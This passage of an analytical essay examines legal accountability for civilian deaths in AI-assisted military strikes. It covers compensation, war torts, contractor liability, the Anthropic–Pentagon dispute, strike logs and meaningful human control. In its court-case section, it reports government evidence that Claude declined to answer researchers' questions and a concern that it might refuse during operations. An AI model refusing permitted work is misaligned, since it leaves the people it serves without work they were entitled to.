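A state that has committed a breach must repair the harm as fully as it can. It may have to restore what it took, pay compensation, or acknowledge the breach and apologise. It must also end any continuing breach, which could mean withdrawing a faulty tool. But the claim usually belongs to the victims' state, not to the victims. Crootof points out that individual civilians may receive nothing even when a state is held accountable.

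### Honest and reasonable mistakes

Pacholska imagines a military base near the front line, with a defence system that flags approaching people as threats if they carry weapons and show signs of hostile intent. One night, villagers fleeing an armed group approach the base carrying machetes for protection. They ignore the warning lights and loudspeakers, and the system flags them. The commander asks his sentries, who also judge the villagers hostile, and he orders the system to fire.

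If the attacker had no other feasible way to check whether the people he targeted were civilians, he complied with the duty to take precautions, but he still attacked civilians. Whether his state breached the principle of distinction depends on whether the principle prohibits all attacks on civilians or only those in which the attacker knows or should know that they are civilians.

Supporters of the stricter view rely on the wording of Additional Protocol I. The basic rule says that civilians must not be the object of attack and does not mention the attacker's state of mind. The provision on grave breaches adds the word "wilfully", so the drafters knew how to require a mental element when they wanted one. The International Law Commission's commentary supports this reading because it treats a state's intention as irrelevant unless the particular obligation makes it relevant.

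Other lawyers answer that directing an attack at civilians implies some intent to hit them. In 2005 the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission accepted that Eritrean shelling had destroyed civilian property, but found no evidence of an intention to target civilians or of other unlawful conduct. In 2017 the High Court in London described the principle of distinction as a ban on "intentional attacks against civilians". Israel, New Zealand and the United States have taken similar positions. New Zealand's military manual says that a commander's decision is not unlawful if a place he honestly believed to be a military target turns out to be civilian.

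Some lawyers also point out that states usually compensate the victims of such mistakes *ex gratia*, meaning voluntarily and without admitting legal responsibility. Pacholska finds this argument weak, because states pay for obvious violations in the same way. She still concludes that the view that an honest and reasonable mistake does not violate the law is defensible, though she calls its support in case law and state practice modest.

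That caution is justified. The Eritrean case concerned damage from shelling, not a misidentified target, and the British remark may not have been necessary to the court's decision. The states that favour the lenient rule also benefit from it when they carry out air strikes. But the strict rule would place an unreasonable demand on the commander at the base, who could have avoided a breach only by letting what looked like an armed attack continue.

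The dispute matters only when the attacker has taken every feasible precaution, and in many strikes the attacker has not. The US investigation of the Kunduz hospital attack found breaches of the rules on both precautions and distinction. At Minab, staff could have compared the old record with a recent photograph, so the United States probably breached its duty to take precautions there, even if none of its officers committed a crime.

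A state may also blame a technical error. According to Pacholska, lawyers usually treat a simple mechanical failure as *force majeure*, an event beyond the state's control that excuses its conduct. A design flaw that the state overlooked is different, because Additional Protocol I requires states to review new weapons before using them. The International Law Commission's articles also rule out *force majeure* if the state helped cause the situation or accepted the risk of it. If an army kept using software after two bombs had landed 80 metres off target, the state could not claim *force majeure* for a third miss.

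Courts would have reason to examine claims of technical error closely. UN experts on the war in Yemen found that the body investigating strikes by the Saudi-led coalition often attributed civilian losses to "technical error", without any apparent change in the coalition's procedures.

### The Vincennes settlement and condolence payments

A state can pay compensation even if it denies breaking the law. In 1989 Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice over the airliner that the USS Vincennes had shot down. The two countries settled in February 1996, before the court reached a judgment. The United States expressed deep regret but did not admit legal liability. It agreed to pay $131.8 million, part of which settled unrelated banking disputes. Of the total, $61.8 million was for the families of the 248 Iranians who died, at $300,000 for each wage-earning victim and $150,000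 for each of the others.

After the Kunduz attack, the US military made what it calls condolence payments, reportedly $6,000 for each person killed and $3,000 for each person injured. The Iranian families received an average of about $249,000, more than 40 times the sum for a death in Kunduz. Neither payment depended on a finding of fault. The most important difference is probably that Iran had a case before a court, which gave it bargaining power that the families in Kunduz lacked.

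Officers can make condolence payments within weeks, and families don't have to prove a breach or wait for two governments to negotiate. But the army that carried out the strike decides whether to pay, how much, and what to say about the cause, and families have nowhere to appeal if they disagree.

The Minab families' position is closer to that of the Kunduz families. Iran based its 1989 case on civil aviation treaties and a 1955 treaty of friendship with the United States. The aviation treaties don't cover a school, and the friendship treaty ended in 2019 after the United States withdrew. Iran can demand reparation, but it has no obvious court to hear the claim unless the United States consents.

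### Crootof's proposal for war torts

A tort is a civil wrong, such as causing an injury by careless driving, for which the victim can claim money. Crootof argues that war needs an equivalent, because criminal law and state responsibility leave what she calls a loophole for accidents. She proposed "war torts" for autonomous weapons in 2016 and extended the idea in 2022 to civilian harm in armed conflict generally, including harm from lawful attacks. A state would have to pay for such harm even if nobody was at fault.

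If a strike hit a block of flats because of a coding error that no feasible test would have found, the victims' families would have to show only that the state's bomb killed their relatives and that the dead were civilians. They would not have to identify the programmer, obtain the code or prove that the analyst had been careless. They could make the same claim if a commander had planned the deaths. Prosecutors could still charge him, because the payment compensates the families and does not replace his punishment.

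Cost is an obvious objection. At the 1996 rates, and counting every adult victim as a wage earner, the United States would owe about $28.5 million for the 155 people killed at Minab, excluding the unborn child. That is roughly the price of a dozen Tomahawk missiles. Compensation for 10,000 civilian deaths in a war would be at least $1.5 billion at the same rates, which a poor state defending itself might be unable to pay. A treaty could set lower amounts or make an aggressor reimburse the defender's payments. Without such a scheme, the victims bear the costs.

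Another objection is that payment would turn civilian deaths into a business expense, so a rich army could afford to be careless. Whether this happens depends on how much the army must pay per death. Suppose an extra check costs $2,000 per target, and checking 100 targets, for $200,000, would prevent one mistaken strike that would kill five people. If compensation is $6,000 per death, the checks save the army only $30,000. At $150,000 per death, they save $750,000, which is more than they cost. The money would also have to come from the budget of the command that carried out the strike, because a commander might never notice a payment from the national treasury.

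Liability without fault would be particularly useful for AI targeting because it would give commanders a financial reason to avoid marginal targets. An army that had to pay only for careless strikes could make 10,000 reasonably careful ones and owe nothing for those that went wrong. If it had to pay for every civilian it killed, its bill would grow with the number of strikes.

An army that pays for civilian deaths also has a motive to record the dead as fighters or deny that the bomb was its own. Its enemy might place rocket launchers among civilians to make attacks more expensive, although some armed groups already do this because civilian deaths damage the attacker's reputation. A compensation scheme would need investigators from outside the army. It could still pay the victims' families while denying payments to any government or armed group that had deliberately put the victims in danger.

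Enforcement is the hardest problem. Space law offers a precedent for liability without fault, since a state that launches a satellite must pay for damage it causes on the ground. After a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million, about half of what Canada had claimed. But states with powerful air forces have less reason to accept such liability for war torts, because they can expect to pay for far more of them than their citizens suffer, whereas any state could be hit by a falling satellite.

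Responsible Statecraft's *Who is responsible when an AI weapon pulls the trigger?* calls for a treaty that would impose liability for civilian harm caused by AI and require disclosure after strikes. It also notes that 12 years of UN talks on autonomous weapons have produced no binding agreement. Limiting liability to AI would also require families to prove that AI had caused the deaths. They might be unable to do so in the Minab case, where people trusted the software to catch an error in the data. A national law covering all mistaken strikes is more realistic because it would need only one legislature, though that legislature would have to vote to pay foreigners for its own army's errors.

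### Why suppliers are hard to sue in the United States

Families cannot normally sue the US government over a wartime strike either. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows some negligence claims against the government but excludes those arising from the military's combatant activities in time of war. Families could try to sue the companies that built the weapons and software instead, but US courts have protected those companies too.

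In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the father of a Marine helicopter pilot who drowned after a crash sued the manufacturer, arguing that the escape hatch should have opened inwards. The government's contract required it to open outwards. The Supreme Court held that a supplier is not liable for a design defect if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the supplier warned the government about the dangers. The Court reasoned that a jury should not make a supplier pay for a design the government chose.

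*Koohi v. United States* (1992) went further. Relatives of people killed on the Iranian airliner sued both the United States and companies that helped build the Vincennes's combat system. A federal appeals court dismissed all the claims. It held that the military owes no duty of reasonable care in wartime to the people against whom it directs force, even if it has mistaken them for someone else. The court reasoned that allowing claims against the manufacturers would have created such a duty indirectly. It therefore did not have to decide whether the system was defective.

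The U.S. Supreme Court's *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026) weakened this protection. In 2016 a Taliban operative employed by a subcontractor of Fluor, a military contractor, blew himself up at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan, killing five people and seriously injuring Winston Hencely, an American soldier who had confronted him. The army found Fluor primarily responsible because it had failed to supervise the man as its contract required. Hencely sued, but the lower courts dismissed his case. They held that nobody could sue a contractor over its part in wartime combat activities under military command, even if it had disobeyed the military's instructions.

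On 22 April 2026 the Supreme Court rejected that rule by six votes to three. It held that a claim can go ahead if the government neither ordered nor authorised the conduct in dispute. It returned the case to the lower courts, where Hencely must still prove his claim that Fluor was negligent.

Justice Samuel Alito predicted in his dissent that Fluor would defend itself by blaming the military for letting a former Taliban member onto the base. A jury might then have to judge commanders' decisions, and the company could demand sensitive documents and question officers. His concern would be stronger in a case about targeting, where almost every document is secret.

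According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), courts now examine the specific conduct instead of applying a blanket rule. But Hencely was an American injured by a contractor's employee, not a foreigner injured by American fire. Under the Supreme Court's ruling, contractors may also still avoid liability when the challenged act was really the military's decision. The majority opinion doesn't mention *Koohi*, whose broad reasoning is difficult to reconcile with the new ruling. Another court could still reach the same result as in *Koohi* by reasoning that the ship's captain decided to fire.

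### Defect claims and misuse claims

After *Hencely*, families' chances of winning a claim against a software supplier depend largely on whose decision they are challenging. The cases below are invented.

| What the supplier did | What the military did | Could a claim go ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| Its update swapped the coordinates of two buildings, contrary to the contract | Used the software without knowing about the fault | Possibly |
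| It met an agreed error rate of 10 per cent and explained the likely errors | Accepted the rate | Probably not |
| It hid tests showing an error rate of 30 per cent in cities | Accepted a rate of 10 per cent and used the software in a city | Possibly |
| Its software correctly found a sentry and estimated that 30 neighbours would die | Approved the strike anyway | Almost certainly not |

A claim over the sentry would require a court to judge the commander's decision, which the protection for combat exists to prevent. A claim over the swapped coordinates concerns an error the military neither wanted nor knew about. So a defect claim could succeed where a misuse claim would fail, although no court has yet applied *Hencely* to AI targeting.

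Companies that sell standard AI models may be more exposed to liability than those that build software to order. *Boyle* generally does not protect a supplier of a stock product, because the government didn't choose its design. It also usually does not apply when the specifications say nothing about the alleged defect. In *Boyle*'s example, the government orders an air conditioner with a certain cooling capacity but leaves its construction to the manufacturer, who remains liable for omitting a safety feature.

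That reasoning could matter for a tool that doesn't warn about old records. If the contract didn't mention warnings, the supplier couldn't claim that the government had told it to leave them out. It would argue instead that the military was responsible for the data and chose to attack without checking. A court would have to decide whether the claim was really about the missing warning or the missing check.

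Human approval also gives suppliers a defence. A company can argue that its software did not cause the deaths because an officer examined the recommendation and made the decision. The argument is weak if the officer had no real chance of catching the error, but victims' families would need military records to prove this. The government can ask a court to keep those records secret, and the case may fail without them. Foreign families would also have to persuade an American court to hear the case, and the court would have to decide which country's law applies.

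Even a successful claim might cost the company little. Crootof writes that military contractors are indemnified against product liability, so taxpayers, soldiers and foreign civilians bear the losses from defects. In her view, suppliers make reliable products mainly because they want further contracts. That incentive depends on the military caring about errors, and an army that never investigates a strike will not penalise the supplier for any error that contributed to it.

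### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A supplier can also try to prevent harm by limiting how customers use its product. Anthropic sold its AI model Claude to the Pentagon with two restrictions, which it calls red lines: no use for mass surveillance of Americans and no use in fully autonomous weapons.

In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic remove them. It wanted a policy permitting "all lawful purposes", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Emil Michael, the under-secretary who led the talks, reportedly argued that the government, not companies, should have the final say over how it uses the technology. Hegseth gave Anthropic until Friday 27 February to agree. Fortune (2026) reported that officials also threatened to declare the company a supply-chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to gain more control over its products.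 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the two threats contradictory because one treated the company as a danger and the other treated Claude as essential to national security.

Amodei refused, and President Trump ordered the government to stop working with Anthropic. On 3 March Hegseth excluded the company from the Pentagon's supply chain under two laws. Amodei told CBS News that the designation was "retaliatory and punitive".

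Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. In August a federal court in California overturned one as unlawful retaliation for the company's public statements. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. According to a summary by the law firm Steptoe, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the judges accepted that lives could be lost if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. The government had shown that Claude once declined to answer researchers' questions at an agency, and that Anthropic had objected to a potential operation as a breach of its terms. The majority held that the law requires only a reasonable concern about risk, while the dissenting judge thought it required malicious intent.

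Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude after deployment. The court still found a risk because Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory push updates to it.

In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, 2026). On 18 November the administration opposed the request, saying that the case raised no legal question important enough for the full court (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). The court had not announced a decision by then.

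Michael's argument is persuasive when the disagreement is about policy. Voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company, and a commander needs to know before an operation whether his tools will work. The argument is less persuasive when the disagreement is about reliability. Crootof describes Anthropic's refusal on autonomous weapons as a contractor's report that its product was unfit for the purpose. Under *Boyle*, suppliers must give such warnings to receive legal protection, so it would be perverse for the government to punish them for doing so. The Pentagon was free to buy from someone else, but its exclusion of Anthropic also restricted the Pentagon's contractors.

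### What a limit based on human approval leaves out

In June 2026 Bloomberg's Emily Chang asked Amodei whether Claude had played a role in the Minab strike. He replied that Anthropic didn't know exactly how the military had used its models, and called the strike a terrible thing. He said that Chang was describing "a use case that doesn't even violate our red lines", according to a machine transcript by Cockatoo. His reason was that "a human made that final call, not Claude".

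News reports later shortened this to a claim that the strike did not breach Anthropic's limits. In context, Amodei was talking about AI-assisted targeting with human approval as a type of use. He presented the attack as an example of why a person must make the final decision, and was not defending it. When Chang also asked whether Claude should have spotted the school, which had a website, Amodei repeated the principle of human approval.

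Anthropic's terms may have been stricter than the red lines. A week before the strike, Fortune reported that the company also banned "lethal" or "kinetic" military uses. Manson and Chang, in *Don't know if Claude AI used in strike at Iran school*, write that Amodei said the use had not violated the company's policies. That is hard to reconcile with Fortune's report, unless the report was wrong or Anthropic did not count help with target selection as a lethal use.

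A rule that a human must make the final decision prohibits drones that choose their own victims, but it permits a planned massacre if an officer approves it. It also permits a strike based on a nine-year-old record, since it doesn't cover the age of the data, the number of targets or the time an analyst has for each. The rule requires only that somebody approve the strike, so Amodei could say that the military had followed it without knowing anything else about how it had used Claude.

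An opinion article in CounterPunch objects that software also shapes commanders' decisions by selecting what they see. Manson and Chang report that even Jack Shanahan, a retired general who supports military AI and once ran the programme behind Maven, worries that officers will use the time AI saves to make more decisions rather than better ones.

Amodei argues that a supplier should not approve or veto individual operations. That is reasonable, but a company can set conditions for a whole category of use without choosing targets, as Anthropic did for autonomous weapons. It could refuse to support target selection unless the customer measures how many errors its reviewers catch, or require a report whenever its model contributes to a strike that kills civilians. The Pentagon would probably resist such terms even more strongly than it resisted the red lines. Without some access to records,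 however, Anthropic cannot tell whether a customer is observing even the existing limits.

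## How investigators tell a decision from a malfunction

Anthropic could not say how the US military had used its model before the Minab strike, and the Pentagon has not published its own report. Without records, victims' families and prosecutors must rely on what the army tells them about the cause. An army can truthfully say that a building was on its target list whether an officer planned to kill the people inside, the software failed, or an analyst approved the file without reading it.

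### What different logs would show

Suppose a bomb hits a fish-packing plant at four in the morning and kills 14 workers. The air force announces that the plant was on its target list as a drone workshop. The table shows three invented sets of records, each consistent with that announcement.

| Record | Planned misuse | System malfunction | Careless reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Software version** | Unchanged for a month | Updated six hours before the strike | Unchanged for a month |
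| **Input data and their age** | Yesterday's drone video of workers unloading fish | Two-day-old pictures of a real drone workshop 2 km away | A 2021 record, from when the navy repaired drones in the building |
| **Recommendation and confidence** | "Food plant, do not strike", 0.94 | "Drone workshop", 0.91, with the plant's coordinates | "Drone workshop", 0.71, with a warning about the record's age |
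| **What the approver saw, and for how long** | The whole file, including an estimate of 14 deaths, for six minutes | The workshop's pictures, for 11 minutes | The label and the warning, for 14 seconds |
| **Overrides** | A colonel changed the label by hand | The analyst rejected 31 of her last 300 recommendations | The analyst rejected none of his last 300 recommendations |
| **Orders and thresholds** | A message telling staff to "empty the port" | Usual pace, with a threshold of 0.8 | 150 targets per analyst per shift, with the threshold cut from 0.8 to 0.7 the day before |

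The colonel's change to the label is strong evidence of misuse, because he had just read that the building was a food plant. If the log kept only the final label, investigators would see "drone workshop" and might suspect the software. A useful log therefore keeps every earlier label and the name of whoever made each change.

To confirm a malfunction, engineers can feed the same data into the same version of the software and see whether the error recurs. If the previous version gives the right coordinates, the update is probably to blame. These tests work only if the army keeps old versions. A language model may answer differently each time, so the log has to include its original output. Investigators would then check other targets processed after the update and find out whether anyone had already reported bombs landing in the wrong place.

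In the third case, the analyst had just over three minutes per target, on average, in an eight-hour shift but used only 14 seconds, so he bears much of the blame. If his commander had demanded 1,500 reviews instead of 150, the analyst would have had about 19 seconds for each, and the commander would deserve more of the blame. Whoever lowered the threshold also shares the blame, because the plant's score of 0.71 would not have put it on the list the day before.

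Investigators can also misread logs. A file may have stayed open for 11 minutes while the analyst was away from the desk. A short review doesn't rule out a planned killing, because an officer who has already decided to kill civilians doesn't need to read the file. He may also give the order by telephone, in which case the logs may not record it. Investigators therefore still need to interview people and read their messages.

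### The death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi

On the night of 2 February 2024, US forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria in response to a drone attack that killed three American soldiers in Jordan. In al-Qaim, an Iraqi town near the Syrian border, a missile destroyed a parked car and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing a few metres away. According to The Independent's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* (2026), he had just stepped out of his house after hearing noise overhead.

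Later that month Schuyler Moore, then Centcom's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that Project Maven had helped find the targets. Maven is a Pentagon programme that uses machine learning to recognise objects in pictures and video. "We've been using computer vision to identify where there might be threats," she said.

The military acknowledged the death separately. In late 2024 it reported that the strike had "more likely than not" killed two civilians, and in July 2025 it confirmed one death, that of an adult man. In January 2025 an air force general signed a two-line letter of condolence to al-Rawi's family, which did not explain what had happened. His brother says the family received no payment.

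The United States has acknowledged killing al-Rawi and using AI that night, but not using AI in the strike that killed him. Airwars and The Independent asked Centcom whether AI had caused the error. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) quotes a spokesperson's reply that there was "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". But the spokesperson added that Centcom had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of those Moore had described.

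The two replies are compatible if investigators found no record either way, but then we learn very little from the first. Centcom also said it had found no errors in the analysts' vetting or in the estimate of civilian casualties. That claim is hard to assess if nobody can tell where the target came from, because an analyst can follow every step correctly while working from a file that was wrong from the start.

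Jessica Dorsey, a professor of international law at Utrecht University, told The Independent that the reply implied the military was not keeping records of how it assessed targets. The records may also exist, but the spokesperson could not see them or the investigators never asked for them. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of US assessments of civilian harm and found none that examined the technology behind the choice of target. Labelling the use of AI is feasible, however. In 2025 the head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs part of Maven, said the agency had created a standard notice for intelligence produced with AI.

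Full records might show that AI had nothing to do with al-Rawi's death. If the car was a legitimate target and he walked towards it after the launch, investigators would look at the timing and the choice of weapon. If software misidentified an ordinary car as a military one, they would look at the people who tested and approved the software. His family can't find out which happened.

In another case, AI's role became public only after seven years. During the 2019 raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, an American attack near the Syrian village of Barisha killed two men in a vehicle and tore off the arm of a third, who said they were farm labourers on their way home. Drawing on a 2026 book by the journalist Katrina Manson, the Airwars investigation *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Maven detected the vehicle after human observers missed it, and that the ground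 commander then called in the attack. If this account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and a person decided it was a threat. The US military rejected the survivor's claim and never released the results of a second review.

### What followed Kunduz and Kabul

Two earlier strikes in Afghanistan show what the US military does when it has detailed records: the 2015 attack on the hospital in Kunduz and the drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021, during the American withdrawal. There is no public evidence that AI recommended either target.

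| | Kunduz, 2015 | Kabul, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| **Deaths** | 42 | 10, including seven children |
| **What the attackers believed** | The building was held by the Taliban | The car carried Islamic State fighters and explosives |
| **Findings** | Human errors, breaches of combat rules and equipment failures | Errors in execution, confirmation bias and poor communication, but no breach of the law |
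| **Discipline** | Administrative action against 16 people | None |
| **Payments** | Reportedly $6,000 for each death | An offer to the families, with no amount announced |
| **Reason for no criminal charges** | The attack was unintentional, and the errors fell short of criminal negligence | It was an honest mistake |
| **What the public received** | A report with names and other details removed | A one-page summary |

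In Kunduz, the records helped investigators separate the crew's errors from those of their headquarters. General John Campbell, who commanded US forces in Afghanistan, said in November 2015 that the gunship's crew had sent the hospital's coordinates to headquarters about a minute before firing. The staff there had access to the no-strike list but did not notice that the coordinates matched an entry on it, a comparison a computer could have made almost instantly.

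The U.S. military's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016) recommended that the commander consider action against 16 people, including a general. According to the U.S. Department of Defense, the penalties included suspension and removal from command, letters of reprimand, counselling and retraining. General Joseph Votel, who announced the results, said such penalties can end a career. The Hill reports that he considered them appropriate because the bombing was unintentional, the fighting was intense and equipment had failed. According to the Washington Examiner's *Military punishes 16 troops in Afghan hospital attack*, he said nobody in the crew or on the ground knew they were firing on a hospital. The investigators were harsher and called the attack a "disproportional response to a threat that didn't exist", The Recorder (2016) reported.

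The air force's inspector general, Sami Said, led a review of the Kabul strike. His team interviewed 29 people, according to Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021). Al Jazeera's *No misconduct in deadly US drone attack in Kabul* (2021) reports that he denied the errors amounted even to negligence. In December 2021 the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, accepted his commanders' advice to punish nobody.

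Said's conclusion is harder to accept than Votel's because confirmation bias, the habit of reading new evidence as support for an existing belief, does not rule out negligence. A team can be negligent because it never tests its first suspicion. The drone team had watched the driver, Zemari Ahmadi, for about eight hours. Kaufman and Liebermann of CNN reported in *Air Force review of Kabul strike that killed 10 civilians* that the review also found evidence of children at the site two minutes before the launch, which the team had not seen. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* objects that a drone strike is a complex analytical operation, unlike a soldier's decision to fire at a car speeding toward a checkpoint.

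Said may have had good answers to these objections, but the full report is classified. According to The Intercept (2021), he did not share the specific intelligence behind the strike. Outsiders can read much of the Kunduz report, so they can challenge it. But the Pentagon rejected calls for an independent inquiry into Kunduz (RFE/RL, 2016), so the military judged its own conduct in both cases.

### Early use of Maven in Somalia

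Without records of individual strikes, researchers can only compare totals. According to Manson's book, Maven reached Baledogle, an airbase in Somalia used by US special forces, in December 2017. In November 2026, Airwars and The Intercept published an analysis by Namir Shabibi of alleged US strikes in Somalia before and after Maven's arrival. Airwars compiled the data from local reports, social media posts, official statements and other public sources. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) summarises the figures, which can be used to calculate deaths per strike.

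| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| **Alleged US strikes** | 64 | 153 |
| **Minimum civilian deaths** | 25 | 79 |
| **Minimum deaths per strike** | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| **Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians** | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase came from the larger number of strikes. If each strike had been as deadly as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, 35 more than in the first period. The other 19 extra deaths reflect a higher toll per strike. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, from roughly nine out of 64 to a little over 30 out of 153, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

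Other changes could explain both increases. In March 2017 President Trump declared parts of Somalia an area of active hostilities. Strikes there had previously required near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would not be harmed. Bot Mutiny reports, citing The Intercept, that US forces then worked under looser rules. Lower-ranking commanders could also approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors. Because the rules changed nine months before Maven arrived, the first period includes months under both strict and loose rules. Comparing only the months after March 2017 would be fairer but would leave few strikes to compare.

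An April 2018 strike that killed a woman and her young daughter shows how hard it is to separate these causes. The Americans had mistaken the two for one adult man. The strike took place under the looser rules, and a military inquiry found that the staff had followed procedure. The Intercept (2023) reports that nobody was held accountable and that relatives said they had received neither compensation nor an apology. Maven had arrived four months before the strike, but it is not publicly known whether it analysed the video.

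Manson writes that the first Maven models sometimes correctly detected fewer than 30 per cent of objects in new terrain, and at times fewer than 10 per cent. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, because developers had first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from there.

*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) finds no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That is fair, but the same data can't show that Maven increased harm either. AI may have contributed to civilian harm without making any errors, by finding more targets, which was one of Maven's goals. To measure Maven's effect, researchers would need to know which strikes used it and compare them with others from the same months under the same rules, but the Pentagon keeps that information secret.

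### Compulsory logs

A law could require every AI decision-support system to automatically keep the records described in the fish-packing example. It could also require anyone assessing civilian harm to state whether software contributed to the choice of target. The second requirement alone would have prevented Centcom's confusion over al-Rawi.

Storing the log would cost little. Hudson, writing for Foreign Policy in Focus, reports that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran. If the military considered ten targets for each strike and kept 100 megabytes on each target, including pictures of the analyst's screen, the log for the whole campaign would take up 13.5 terabytes, which fits on a few ordinary hard drives. Full drone video would need far more space, but militaries already store much of it. The software should record the log in the background, because filling in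 forms would leave analysts less time to check targets.

Secrecy is a more serious objection. An enemy who stole a log could learn which phones an army can intercept and what its software fails to notice, and use this to hide. But armies already store the intelligence itself, so this is a reason to protect logs rather than do without them. When a strike takes place, the army could send an outside body a hash of the log, which is a short code computed from the file. In practice, any later change to the file produces a different code, so the outside body could detect tampering without reading the file, though it could not detect an order that nobody had entered in the log.

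An army might also discard logs that would damage its case. A legislature could discourage this by requiring courts that hear compensation claims to presume, if the army does not produce the log, that it failed to check the target. A criminal court could not presume this, because prosecutors must prove guilt. If families could be compensated without proving fault, they would not need the logs, but engineers would still need them to prevent further errors.

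### Independent investigators

Civil aviation separates finding causes from assigning blame. Under international rules, the purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent another accident. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes independently of airlines, manufacturers and the aviation regulator, and nobody may use its reports as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. Investigators hope this encourages pilots and engineers to speak more freely.

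A similar body for military strikes could compare cases across commands, and might find that one old database had contributed to three of them. But the aviation model is based on the assumption that everyone involved wanted the aircraft to land safely, which is false when misuse is planned. A colonel who relabelled a food plant should not be able to use a confidential interview for protection, so the investigators would have to hand a case to prosecutors once they found signs of a deliberate attack on civilians. The US Air Force already runs two inquiries after serious crashes of its own aircraft, one that takes confidential testimony to improve safety and another that produces a public account of what happened.

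Armies will object to showing outsiders secret intelligence. In 2023, US forces killed Lutfi Hasan Masto in Syria after mistaking him for a member of al-Qaeda. The US Department of Defense found that the strike had complied with the law but said it could not share many of the facts. Investigators with security clearances could examine such facts and publish a limited account. It might state that a record was five years old and that the analyst had 14 seconds, without naming the record's source. The government would still control who received a clearance, so the legislature should appoint the investigating body's leaders and receive its full reports.

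Investigations also take staff away from a war. Said's team interviewed 29 people about one strike, so 100 similar investigations would require 2,900 interviews. The body could investigate every strike that killed, for example, ten or more civilians, and a random sample of the rest. Without the sample, investigators might never notice an error that kills one person at a time.

### Suspending a tool after grave harm

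Hudson asks why Maven, a system designed to speed up military action, has no equally clear public requirement to slow down after grave harm. The Pentagon made Maven a permanent programme while the inquiry into the Minab strike was under way.

The US military does suspend equipment when its own people die. After an Osprey aircraft crashed off Japan in November 2023, killing all eight airmen on board, the services grounded the fleet for about three months. They accepted the disruption to operations because they did not yet know whether the fault would recur, and the same reasoning applies to targeting software.

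Commanders will object that suspending the software during a war could get their own soldiers killed, and that an enemy might exploit the suspension. Suspending it could also harm civilians if staff went back to a less accurate method. Suppose the software gets 5 per cent of targets wrong and analysts without it get 10 per cent wrong. If the army continues to attack 1,000 targets, suspending the software raises the number of wrong strikes from 50 to 100. If analysts working by hand can prepare only 200 targets, the number falls to 20, but the army gives up 800 attacks, some of which may have been important.

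A narrow suspension would answer much of this objection. After the harbour strike, the air force could return to the previous version of the software if the update was at fault, or stop using records more than a year old if the data were at fault. It would not have to switch off the whole system, and the software that warns soldiers of incoming rockets could keep running. The suspension could begin automatically and last at least 72 hours. After that, a senior officer could lift it only by signing a statement of what had changed.

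If the colonel planned the deaths, suspending the software would do little good, because it had correctly identified the plant. The air force would need to suspend the colonel and review every other label he had changed.

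## What meaningful human control requires in each case

"Meaningful human control" is the best-known attempt to define what people must contribute to an attack beyond formal approval. States have debated the phrase, and the terms that replaced it, for more than ten years. A colonel who relabels a food plant so that he can bomb it has full control of his software, while an analyst who gets twenty seconds to approve a target may control very little, even though her name is on the approval.

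### From a campaign to treaty talks

Article 36, a British non-profit, began promoting the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. In a 2016 briefing paper for the group, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes started from two claims they thought most people shared, that a machine should not use force without any human control, and that a person who presses a button because a computer tells him to, without understanding the situation, is not really in control. From early on, the phrase therefore covered people who approve a computer's recommendations as well as autonomous weapons.

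*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) summarises Roff and Moyes's test as deliberate human judgement over each attack. It also cites the legal scholar Merel Ekelhof, who found that people exercise control throughout the targeting cycle, not only when a weapon is fired. These views can lead to different conclusions about the same strike, for example, if the analyst had no real room for judgement about the target but the officer who set the software's threshold a month earlier had a lot.

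Most of the diplomacy has taken place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its member states began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014 and later handed the subject to a group of government experts. The group works by consensus, so one member can block a proposal (Carnegie Endowment, *Understanding the Global Debate on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, 2024). In 2019 the group agreed on eleven guiding principles, which affirm that people remain accountable but do not mention meaningful human control.

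By 2025 the group's drafts referred instead to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Delegates were still debating the phrase's meaning that September, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. Campaigners noticed that the word "meaningful" was gone, and the programme published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, for the group's last session in 2026 lists a side event on "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'".

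### Tracking and tracing

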